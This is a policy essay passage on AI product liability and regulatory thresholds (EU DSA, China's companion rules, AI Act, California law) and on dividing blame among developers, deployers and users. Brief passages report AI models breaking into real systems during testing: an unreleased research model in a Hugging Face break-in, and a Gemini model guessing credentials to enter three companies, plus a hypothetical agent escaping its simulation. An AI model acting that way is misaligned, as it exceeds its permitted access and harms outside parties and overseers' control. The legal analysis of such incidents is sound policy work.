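The benefits of a product also grow with its use, sometimes faster than the number of users. A fault that strikes one use in a million will show up about 100 times in 100 million uses, so a company with many users can find and repair faults that a small competitor may never see. A liability schedule that drove users from one large, well-monitored chatbot to twenty small ones could increase the number of injuries. It would also encourage companies to split into subsidiaries on paper. With an exponent of 1.2, ten subsidiaries with 10 million users each would pay about $158 million in total, compared with $251 million for a single company, with no change in public safety. The schedule would also require agreement on how to count users, which is difficult.

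A product with few users can still do grave harm. The most active model in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so it had no public users. OpenAI would have owed nothing for it under any liability schedule based on user numbers. The developer of a tool with few users would owe almost nothing even if the tool helped one of them build a biological weapon. Counting users works tolerably for harms that strike users at random, such as those from bad advice about wet electrical equipment, but badly for harms that a single use can cause on a large scale.

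Fixed sums for each violation have the opposite fault, because they can ruin a company over a minor wrong. Ohm mentions $10,000 per victim for wiretapping. At that rate, a company found to have illegally recorded its customers' chats would owe $10 billion if it had 1 million customers and $1 trillion if it had 100 million, even if the recordings had caused almost no damage. These totals rise only in proportion to the number of victims, but they are ruinous because the amount per victim may far exceed the harm. Adding an exponent would make that worse, so lawmakers who want a steeper schedule would first have to lower the fixed sum.

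American courts have sometimes gone to the other extreme. Under the economic loss rule, a person who loses money but suffers no injury or property damage usually cannot sue for carelessness. McKenna and Hartzog note that the rule is usually justified on the ground that liability would otherwise become unmanageable for the parties and the courts. They write that when somebody's conduct harms enough people, "the system is inclined to deny liability altogether". A million customers who dropped valid insurance claims on a chatbot's advice might therefore recover nothing in tort, even though a single customer injured by an electric shock could recover in full. For purely financial harm, liability proportional to the number of users would already be a large increase.

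### Rules that depend on something other than users

Some proposals avoid these problems by ignoring the number of users. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) bases liability on how strong an AI is in autonomy, generality and intelligence. By default, companies would be strictly liable for any harm caused by the most powerful systems, and each company involved could be made to pay for all of it. Exceptions include weak AI and systems whose makers can show that the expected harm is negligible. Under this rule, the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face might well count as dangerous, while an insurer's chatbot with 100 million users might not.

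Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, sort liability partly by how a system is deployed. A version of their proposal appeared in 2023, during the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Their term "deployment frequency" means how often a system's makers update and redeploy it, not how many people use it. Software that reads number plates at a car park needs to be trained only once, because plates seldom change, while a chatbot needs new data all the time.

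They combine this with the source of the problem. Exogenous problems come from outside, as when the world changes and the training data goes out of date. Endogenous problems result from somebody's behaviour, as when users feed the system misleading data or attack it.

| Source of the problem | System deployed once | System updated continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | Developer liable | Developer liable |
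| Endogenous | Deployer liable | Developer and deployer jointly liable |

If a country changes the layout of its number plates, the developer of a car park's plate-recognition system should supply an update. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park's operator bears the loss, since it could have guarded against the fraud. With a chatbot, what users type can feed back into the model, so both the developer and the deployer should have a reason to prevent abuse. Kretschmer and colleagues would also make both responsible for correcting unlawful outputs quickly, and would bar developers from passing that duty to deployers by contract. Developers could escape liability only by disclosing enough about the data and other inputs they had used.

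The matrix determines who pays, and the amount would still depend on the harm, so it could be used with any of the schedules above. For the insurer's chatbot, who pays would depend on the cause of the fault. If the model's training data contained outdated safety advice about flooded homes, the developer would pay. If customers had taught the chatbot the bad advice through their messages, the developer and the insurer would pay together.

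## Laws whose duties begin at a set number of users

A government can impose duties on companies that reach a set number of users, instead of waiting for the courts. These companies may have to assess their risks, hire an auditor or file a report. Such laws do little for a customer who has already been harmed and still has to sue.

Legislators writing such a law have to decide who counts as a user, such as whether to include someone who opened an account two years ago and never returned. They also have to decide what period the count covers, who does the counting, and what happens if the number of users falls back below the threshold.

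The higher the threshold, the more people can be harmed before the duties begin. China has set a threshold of 100,000 monthly users for AI companions, and the European Union has set one of 45 million for online platforms and search engines. A fault that harms one user in a million has probably hurt nobody at 100,000 users, but about 45 people at 45 million.

### The European Union's threshold of 45 million

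The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 covers online services that pass on other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. All of them have some duties, but the strictest apply only to platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That is about 10% of the EU's population, according to the European Commission's *Application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), which reviews how the threshold has worked. The Commission must adjust the threshold if the population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level. So far the population has grown by only 2.7 million, or about 0.6%.

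Companies count their own users and must publish the average every six months. Regulators can ask how a company calculated its figure. Withholding the number doesn't exempt a company, because the Commission may then use other information, according to the text of the act in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

Once a service crosses the threshold, the Commission has to designate it before the stricter duties apply, and the company then has four months to comply. The European Commission's *DSA*, a short guide to the rules, lists the duties. The company must identify the risks its service poses in areas such as illegal content, elections, the protection of minors and users' wellbeing, report them to the Commission and act to reduce them. It must also have an independent auditor check its compliance at least once a year, give regulators and approved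 researchers access to data, and offer recommendations that do not rely on a profile of the user. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to 6% of their annual global turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

One of these duties resembles pre-release testing. Before a designated company launches a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on the listed risks, it must assess those risks. The act does not set a number of tests, so a company could probably comply with far fewer than the 3 million test runs without a failure that it would need to support a claim that its failure rate is below one in a million.

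The duties end only after the service has stayed below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year. This rule stops services near the threshold from gaining and losing the duties every few months. Roblox, a gaming platform that the Commission designated in August 2026, had only 1.6 million more users than the threshold. If it lost 2 million users, it would still have the duties for at least another year. By November 2025 the Commission had ended one designation. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) identifies it as that of Stripchat, a pornographic site.

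### How ChatGPT crossed the threshold

OpenAI publishes a user count for ChatGPT's web search feature. The first two figures in this table come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

| Six months ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
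| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

In October 2025, Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission had begun to assess whether the act's strictest rules should apply to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's user numbers were no longer in doubt, but lawyers were debating whether a service that writes an answer, rather than returning a list of links, is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is, and on 31 August 2026 the Commission agreed. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply. The full press release calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web. ChatGPT is the first chatbot to receive this status,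 according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

The duties therefore begin about 15 months after the end of the first period in which OpenAI's user count exceeded 45 million. By September 2026, the count was more than four times that threshold.

The count also leaves out people who only chat. OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April 2025, just after a period in which ChatGPT search had averaged 41.3 million users in the EU, slightly below the threshold of 45 million. But 500 million people worldwide were using ChatGPT each week. If a tenth of them were in the EU, a count of all its users would have passed the threshold.

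It is still unclear how far the duties apply to ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission does not appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions, and that it designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. They see a case for treating chat as a "related system", which would bring it into OpenAI's risk assessment. This matters because people who become emotionally reliant on a chatbot do so mainly by talking to it, and may never use it to search the web.

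The insurer's chatbot would probably remain outside these rules even with 100 million users. Vermeulen and Lemoine quote the act's definition of a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", whereas the chatbot answers from the insurer's own documents. The Commission's 2025 review says that AI systems will face the strictest duties if they both meet the definition of a platform or search engine and reach the threshold. A chatbot that meets neither definition falls outside those duties however many users it has.

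### China's lower thresholds

China's interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services, such as virtual companions, that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules exclude customer service and general question-answering that involve no such interaction. A Chinese legal commentary on Mondaq warns that the rules could still cover a product called a "work assistant" if it remembers an employee's moods and keeps up a relationship with them.

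The measures require a safety assessment on several occasions, which Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, lists:

- when a company launches a human-like service or adds such features to an existing one;
- when new technology significantly changes the service;
- when it has 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- when it may endanger national security or the public interest;
- in other cases that the regulators specify.

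The company sends its report to the provincial office of the internet regulator, which reviews the reports every year. The assessment covers training data and how the company responds to users in crisis, protects children and elderly people, and handles complaints. It also covers the number of users, their ages and how long they spend on the service. App stores must check that a company has completed the assessment before they list its app.

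Most of the other duties apply from the first user. For example, a service may not offer virtual partners to children of any age, and it must tell users that they are talking to an AI. If a user shows signs of dependence, it must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. The threshold only requires the company to assess safety again. This is a sensible use of a threshold, because by then the company has evidence it could not have had at launch. If 100,000 people had used a companion and none had come to harm, the zero-failure bound would put the rate of harm below 3 in 100,000 users, provided the company would have heard about every case.

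The number of registered accounts mostly rises, because people abandon accounts without closing them, so a service could reach 1 million accounts with only 20,000 regular users. The number of monthly users can fall. Reaching the threshold on either count triggers the assessment, which makes the rule harder to avoid.

The fines are small compared with the European ones. They reach 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and 200,000 yuan when a violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm. A large company would worry much more about the regulators' power to stop the service. The Mondaq commentary reports that several leading AI apps planned to close their agent services on the day the measures took effect, and some were moving them to separate apps. It treats the position of services already running as unsettled, and suggests that their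 owners consider their user numbers, their risks and whether a regulator has contacted them.

### User numbers in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses the number of users in a more limited way. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Developers must evaluate these models, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeded 10^25 arithmetic operations.

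The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, by applying the criteria in the act's Annex XIII. Two of them concern users. One is the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure. The other is the model's reach in the EU market, which is presumed to be high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Neither number triggers any duty automatically, because the Commission weighs them alongside other criteria, such as the model's size, training data and benchmark results.

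Counting businesses makes sense for a developer whose model reaches the public through other companies' products, but it ignores how many people each company serves. A developer that supplies 10,000 small bakeries meets the presumption, while one that supplies only the insurer has a single business user, even if the insurer's chatbot serves 100 million people.

### Thresholds based on training compute or revenue

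California's 2025 law on advanced AI sets its thresholds by computing power and revenue rather than number of users. Its fullest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended in 2026 to use nearly the same test.

| Law | What it counts | Threshold | What begins there |
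|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Average monthly users in the EU | 45 million | Risk assessments, yearly audits, access to data |
| China's measures | Registered or monthly active users | 1 million or 100,000 | A further safety assessment |
| EU AI Act | Training compute, with users among the other criteria | 10^25 operations | Model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports |
| California's law | Training compute and yearly revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million | A published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |

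A developer knows a model's training compute before anyone uses the model, so duties based on compute can begin before release, when testing is most useful. Compute is also a rough guide to what a model can do, so a compute threshold suits harms that a single use could cause, such as help with a biological weapon. Such a threshold would also have covered the unreleased research model in the Hugging Face break-in, if that model's training was large enough.

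But a regulator can't tell from a model's training compute how many people it reaches. The insurer might choose a small, cheap model, which could serve 100 million people even if it was trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. A small model can also learn from the outputs of a larger one and become more capable than its training compute suggests.

A revenue threshold picks out companies that can afford the duties, but it misses a new company with a powerful model, plenty of investors' money and few sales. California's law is also limited in the harm it covers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so a chatbot that injured 100 people in separate incidents would not fit the definition.

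User thresholds suit the harms that these laws miss, including those, such as emotional reliance, that many people suffer a little at a time. A government worried about both these harms and catastrophes needs both kinds of threshold, and either one should be enough to trigger duties.

### What goes wrong in counting users

*Regulating Internet Services by Size* (Goldman and Miers, 2021) sets out the practical objections to proposals for heavier rules on large internet services. Eric Goldman is a law professor at Santa Clara University, and Jess Miers was then a policy analyst at Google. The proposals included bills to narrow Section 230, the US law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Their size tests ranged from 1 million monthly visitors with $50 million in revenue to 30 million American users with $1.5 billion in revenue.

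They accept that there can be good reasons to treat large companies differently, since harm may increase with size and a new company may be less able to afford compliance. However, they think a good rule should usually apply to everyone and legislators should drop a bad one altogether. They also object to most ways of measuring size. For example, a company can serve many more people without hiring many more staff, and its stock market value reflects investors' hopes.

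Companies also define "user" in their own ways. Goldman and Miers point out that Facebook counted people who had visited through its Messenger app, and that each service decides how to treat suspected bots. Hardly anyone audits the counts. Chatbot users are now harder to count because many are programs working for a person or another company. OpenAI warns that its European user count is only for complying with the Digital Services Act and should not be relied on for anything else.

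Legislators must also decide what counts as one service. A law about Google could apply to the parent company, to Gmail or to a single web address. A newspaper with many readers may have few who post comments, so a law on user comments that counted every reader might lead it to close its comment section. Zalando, an online shop that sells its own goods alongside those of other traders, made a similar argument when it challenged its designation. The EU's General Court upheld the designation in September 2025.

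Counting users by location is also difficult, because a service often cannot tell where its users are, especially within a country. A law that counts only local users might lead companies to collect more data about where people live.

Some popular services have little money. Goldman and Miers give the example of Wikimedia, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, which received about $120 million in donations in 2019–20 and had about 250 employees. Their concern was justified, since the European Commission included Wikipedia in its first group of very large platforms in 2023.

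These laws count users, but failures also depend on how often each person uses a product, which matters a great deal for AI. Suppose 10 million people each send a companion app 100 messages a month, while 50 million people each ask a search chatbot 4 questions a month. The companion app receives 1 billion messages and the search chatbot 200 million, so if the chance of failure per message is the same, the companion app will fail five times as often. Yet only the search chatbot would be large enough to face the strictest duties under the European threshold. China's assessment does consider how long people spend on the service.

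### The sudden cliff at the threshold

When duties begin at a threshold, one additional user can trigger all of them at once, whereas the payment schedules discussed earlier rise gradually. Suppose the threshold is 45 million users, and that each year compliance costs $10 million and each user brings in $2 of profit. A service just below the threshold makes about $90 million. Once it crosses, it makes less than that until it reaches 50 million users, so an owner who does not expect to grow that far has a good reason to stay below the threshold.

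Goldman and Miers note that if duties apply as soon as a company reaches a set number of users, it must spend money on compliance beforehand, and the money is wasted if it never reaches that number. The company might split its service across several web addresses to keep the user count of each one low. It might also sell itself to a larger rival that already has a compliance department, leaving customers with fewer companies to choose from.

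### Possible repairs

Goldman and Miers suggest that legislators:

- define users precisely, and require companies to publish and audit the count, while recognising that audits will be expensive for some;
- test a draft law against many different kinds of service before passing it;
- combine several measures, such as users and revenue, and regulate only a service that meets all of them;
- average the number of users over at least 12 months, to smooth out holidays and brief fashions;
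- give a company that crosses the threshold time to comply.

The European rules already do some of this, with a six-month average and four months to comply. A longer average would not have helped ChatGPT much, because its two counts for the year to September 2025 average about 81 million. It could have helped Shein, a clothing retailer that opened its marketplace to other sellers in the EU in June 2023. Shein reported 108 million monthly users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it two months later. Under a strict 12-month average, regulators would have had to wait until at least June 2024. New AI products can grow that fast, so the delay could cover the period when a company knows least about its product's faults.

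Combining measures also has a drawback. If the European law applied only to services above a certain revenue as well as a certain number of users, Wikipedia might escape duties it can hardly afford. But a free chatbot with 100 million users and no income would also be exempt, though its users face the same risks as anyone else's. It would be better to protect non-profits by making the duties cheaper for them, for example by paying for their audits.

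The phase-in period seems to me the easiest suggestion to accept, provided it is short and the company must report serious incidents in the meantime. It does not remove the cliff, but legislators could make the cliff smaller by adding duties in steps, perhaps at 1 million, 10 million and 45 million users.

### Models that anyone can download

Developers that publish their models' weights can't count their users. They may know how many times people downloaded the files from a particular site, but one download might serve the insurer's 100 million customers, while a thousand others might come from programmers who tried the model for an afternoon. People also copy the files, retrain them and publish the results under new names. The AI Act's count of registered business users is little use for these models, because nobody has to register.

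Rules work better when they apply to whoever runs the service. China's measures count the users of each companion app, so an app built on a downloaded model is subject to the same threshold as any other. But the app's owner may know little about how the original developer trained the model, and will struggle to assess that part of the risk.

This approach can still miss a fault that many small services share. Suppose 1,000 companion apps run on the same downloaded model, and each has 90,000 monthly users and fewer than 1 million registered ones. Together they reach 90 million people, if no one uses two of them, and a fault that harms one user in a million would hurt about 90. None of the apps would reach the Chinese threshold, so user numbers alone would not require any of them to repeat the assessment made at launch. If the model was large enough, a compute threshold would apply to its developer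 regardless of how many people downloaded it.

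## How responsibility is divided among developers, deployers, testers and users

The laws and payment schedules described so far set how much a company owes as its product gains users. They mostly don't specify which company owes it when a developer, a deployer and an outside tester have all worked on a chatbot that harms a customer.

### One injury and four parties

Suppose the insurer buys access to a developer's model, trains it further on old call-centre transcripts, gives it a name and offers it to 10 million customers. Before the sale, the developer paid an outside tester a fixed fee of $200,000 to examine the original model for five days. A customer with a flooded kitchen asks whether it is safe to switch the electricity back on. The chatbot says yes, and the customer suffers an injury that costs $500,000.

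Each party had some chance to prevent this. The costs in the table are illustrations.

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | Cost of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That its model sometimes gives wrong safety advice | The original training, and updates for every company that uses the model | $2 million to repair the model |
| Insurer | That customers would write in after floods | The transcripts, the instructions, the filters and the decision to launch | $20,000 to add and check a rule about wet electrics |
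| Tester | What it found in five days with the original model | Its choice of tests and the contents of its report | $5,000 for flood questions, which could not have covered the insurer's version |
| Customer | That the kitchen was wet, but not that the advice was wrong | Whether to touch the switch | $150 for an electrician |

The customer's precaution costs the least for one person, but customers can't tell which answers are wrong, so everyone who asks the question would have to call an electrician. If 10,000 customers ask in a year, they would spend $1.5 million to avoid a danger that the insurer could remove for $20,000.

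Economists call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the least-cost avoider, and many of them want the law to make that party bear the loss. In this example, that party is the insurer. If more than 100 companies use the same model and each needs its own $20,000 rule, it becomes cheaper for the developer to repair the model once. A developer with many business customers also hears about faults that no single customer would recognise as a pattern.

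This assumes the fault was in the original model. If the insurer's transcripts introduced it, as they might have, the developer's repair would not have helped. Engineers could find out by asking both versions the same flood questions thousands of times, if the developer had kept the version it sold.

### When some users are certain to be careless

Wide use strengthens the case for holding the producer responsible. Suppose 10,000 customers ask the chatbot and one in 50 of them, or 200 people, get the dangerous answer. Suppose also that 95% of those people would check before touching the switch. If only ten people had received the answer, there would be a 60% chance that all ten checked. With 200 people, the chance that they all check is about one in 29,000, and about ten will act on the advice without checking. The company can call each of those people careless, but it could have predicted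 roughly how many there would be.

A warning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a notice halved the share of careless customers, about five people would still act on the advice, and the chance that nobody did would be less than 1%. The producer has to repair the product only once, while users would have to be careful every time.

The argument is weaker for deliberate misuse. Unlike a tired homeowner, a fraudster tries to defeat safeguards and will look for a way round each repair. A producer that had to pay for every fraud could do little to reduce its losses. One compromise is to make the fraudster pay first and the producer pay only what the victim can't collect. In practice the producer would often pay everything, because fraudsters are hard to find.

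### The case for contracts and user responsibility

Some writers would leave more of the loss with users. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, by Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, criticises a US Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable when users broke securities laws with the providers' tools, unless the providers had taken reasonable preventive steps. A brokerage has compliance staff and knows what it is using the tool for, so it can probably avoid a violation more cheaply than a developer guarding against every possible one. Even a private investor can buy legal advice about one known transaction. Solowey also expects that regulators and claimants would pursue the AI company whenever they could, because it has the most money, leaving it to pay for other people's violations.

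This argument is persuasive when applied to a brokerage, or to anyone who knows they are doing something risky. It fits the homeowner badly, because they consulted the chatbot to find out whether the switch was dangerous.

*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, favors dividing responsibility by contract. AI systems acting for the developer and its business customer would negotiate terms that depend on the risk, so a florist would get more generous protection than a hospital. Developers would be shielded from tort claims, which are lawsuits for harm that do not depend on a contract, and lawmakers could set minimum terms. Businesses would know in advance what they would receive if the model failed, instead of relying on the uncertain outcome of a lawsuit. According to the essay, such contracts are unlikely to deal with catastrophes.

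The developer and the insurer could probably agree on sensible terms, since both can read a contract and estimate the cost of a flood. A reader of the essay objected that the harder question concerns injured people who have no contract with the developer. The essay would allow terms that compensate these people, but they would then lose their right to sue the developer because of an agreement that others had negotiated.

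### The European Union's product liability directive

Companies may use contracts to divide a loss among themselves, but under the European Union's product liability directive no contract can reduce what they owe the injured person. The insurer would count as a manufacturer if it presented the chatbot as its own, and the developer would count as the manufacturer of a component. If both are liable, the customer can claim the whole $500,000 from either, and whichever pays can try to recover a share from the other. If the insurer went bankrupt, the developer could have to pay the full amount.

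A court may reduce the award if the customer was also at fault, but not because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. A warning does not make a defective product safe. Manufacturers must also allow for foreseeable misuse, including mistakes by inattentive people.

The directive gives each company some defences. The developer escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the insurer's product design or instructions. It can also argue that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. That argument fails if the defect came from the developer's own update, the lack of a safety update it could have supplied, or a substantial modification it allowed.

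Unless a more specific rule applies, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases or changes the danger. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes the manufacturer of the new version. A developer that sells customers a service for retraining its model has presumably allowed the retraining, so it would have to prove that the insurer's design caused the fault. If the insurer had instead used a free model from a non-commercial project, the project would not be liable under the directive, and the insurer would be liable for the model's defects.

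It is less clear whether the directive covers bad advice. Under the new rules, software is a product but information is not. In a 2021 case under the old rules, a newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A company could argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. The better view is probably that software is defective if it generates dangerous answers, since the legislators wanted manufacturers to remain liable for products that can develop unexpected behaviour.

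No court has had to decide this under the new rules, because they cover only products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but in May the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December". Legal 500 notes that the new rules remove the €500 threshold for property damage. This helps claimants when a fault causes many people small losses.

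Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many have been slow. In June 2026, only Hungary had passed a law, and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland still had not published a draft on 4 December, although the responsible department expected to meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An injured person usually can't sue a private company under a directive alone, so in a country that misses the deadline they may have to rely on older national law.

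The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault, including claims by businesses. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, says that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, at a time of wider concern about over-regulation. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each country's law.

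### The Munich ruling on Google's summaries

Google both developed and deployed AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. The summaries had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. In June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google, forbidding most of the claims the publishers had complained about, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

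German courts limit search engines' liability because search engines only help people find what others have written. The Munich court did not extend this to Google's AI summaries. They contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, so the court treated them as Google's own statements. Google argued that users could check the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that readers could understand the summary without the sources, and that a reader's ability to disprove a false statement does not normally excuse whoever made it.

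The publishers were not Google's customers in this dispute, so no contract with users could have protected them. But the court also relied on Google's sole influence over the AI and its algorithms. The insurer rents its model and has less influence, so part of the reasoning would not apply to the insurer.

Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that a company should be responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a discount its chatbot had promised, rejecting the airline's claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Solowey objects that even with human employees, courts often have to decide whether the person was acting within the job. A chatbot that answers customers' questions on an insurer's own website would probably be acting within its job.

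Schneier also estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than 5 trillion searches a year. This assumes every search produces a summary, so the real number is lower, but a hundredth of the estimate would still be 160 a second. The injunction requires Google to stop making particular claims and does not award damages. It is not final, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal.

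### American suits and bills

American case law is less settled. In the *Garcia* case against Character Technologies, the maker of a companion chatbot, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the claims could also proceed against Google as an alleged component maker. The mother who sued alleged that Google had helped develop the underlying model. The case was settled, so nobody knows whether she could have proved this, but the ruling gives other claimants a way to sue a company that helped build a product sold under another company's name.

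OpenAI has blamed the user in at least one case. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission. The twelve coordinated cases in California could show how far such terms protect a company that knows many teenagers use its product.

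American courts have treated false statements about people differently from the Munich court. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong and the journalist had not believed the claim. In a similar suit against Microsoft over its Bing chatbot, a federal court in Maryland paused the case in 2024 so that the parties could go to private arbitration.

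Congress is considering bills that would divide responsibility more explicitly. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act by 1 October 2026, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. It covers hacking by AI agents and, as the news site MeriTalk explains, sets a different test for each party:

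- An operator is liable if it knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage.
- A developer is liable, in criminal and civil law, if it knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards.

The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop an offence, and Murphy has said that company heads could face prison. The tests roughly match what each party knows and controls, since the developer is best placed to measure the agent's hacking ability and the operator decides where to use it. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, so the bill may not become law.

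A separate draft bill, which Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September, would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published the text by 14 September. A duty limited to catastrophes would not help the customer in the flooded kitchen, and the override might, depending on its wording, remove state rules that would help.

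### How mock jurors divide the blame

If a case goes to trial in the United States, jurors may have to express each party's fault as a percentage. Some of them will want to blame the AI, which can't pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to that share of the blame. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four stories about accidental harm, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The participants judged both stories three times:

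1. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself.
2. The researchers told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and they divided the fault among the other three.
3. The researchers explained the legal rules that turn fault into money, and the participants divided the fault again while a calculator showed what each party could have to pay.

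Of the 190 participants who passed a reading check on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They did so more often in the two stories where the deployer had contributed to the harm. The table shows how three participants who began with identical verdicts on the leaked manuscript reassigned the AI's 15% of the fault.

| Verdict | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
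| All three, first stage | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant 167, second stage | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant 99, second stage | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant 33, second stage | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant 167 moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Participant 99 scaled up everyone's share in proportion. Participant 33 moved blame from the deployer to the victim and the user.

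Of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) shifted some of its share to the victim or the user. This count treats any result in which the deployer does not absorb the AI's full share as "leakage", a standard the researchers do not fully commit to. With proportional scaling as the standard instead, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). The lower figure is safer because Participant 99's verdict is hard to call unfair.

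The shift can cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose a jury assigns 20% of the fault for a $500,000 loss to the flooded customer, 65% to the insurer and 15% to the chatbot. The customer receives $400,000 if the insurer absorbs the chatbot's share, but $325,000 if the customer absorbs it. Some states bar any award once the victim's share of the fault reaches a limit, and a few bar it if the victim has any fault.

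Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying joint and several liability to those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, so that a victim could collect the full award from any of them. One objection might be that jurors would invent a little fault for a rich company to make it pay. In the third stage of an experiment, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a legal threshold after participants had learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that disclosing such a rule raised the share of verdicts on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

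That effect is small, though it comes from people who read short stories without hearing lawyers or evidence, or deliberating with other jurors. The proposal would also not help the flooded customer, who is both user and victim, because any blame shifted to "the user" reduces the award. The study had no separate developer because the researchers expect developers and deployers to divide losses by contract. In certain discrimination cases over automated decisions, a 2026 Colorado law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

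### Harm done during testing

All of these rules fit poorly when an AI system harms somebody before any customer has used it, as in the July 2026 incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes another case, which Google disclosed in September. During a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model found information online, guessed credentials and entered three real companies' systems.

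The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers the lab incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes them as the first test of the Commission's enforcement powers, which took effect in August.

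The exclusion does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, in order to gather data. If an agent escapes from a simulation and breaks into a real company, the company testing it can argue that the exclusion still applies because it had not planned a test outside the simulation.

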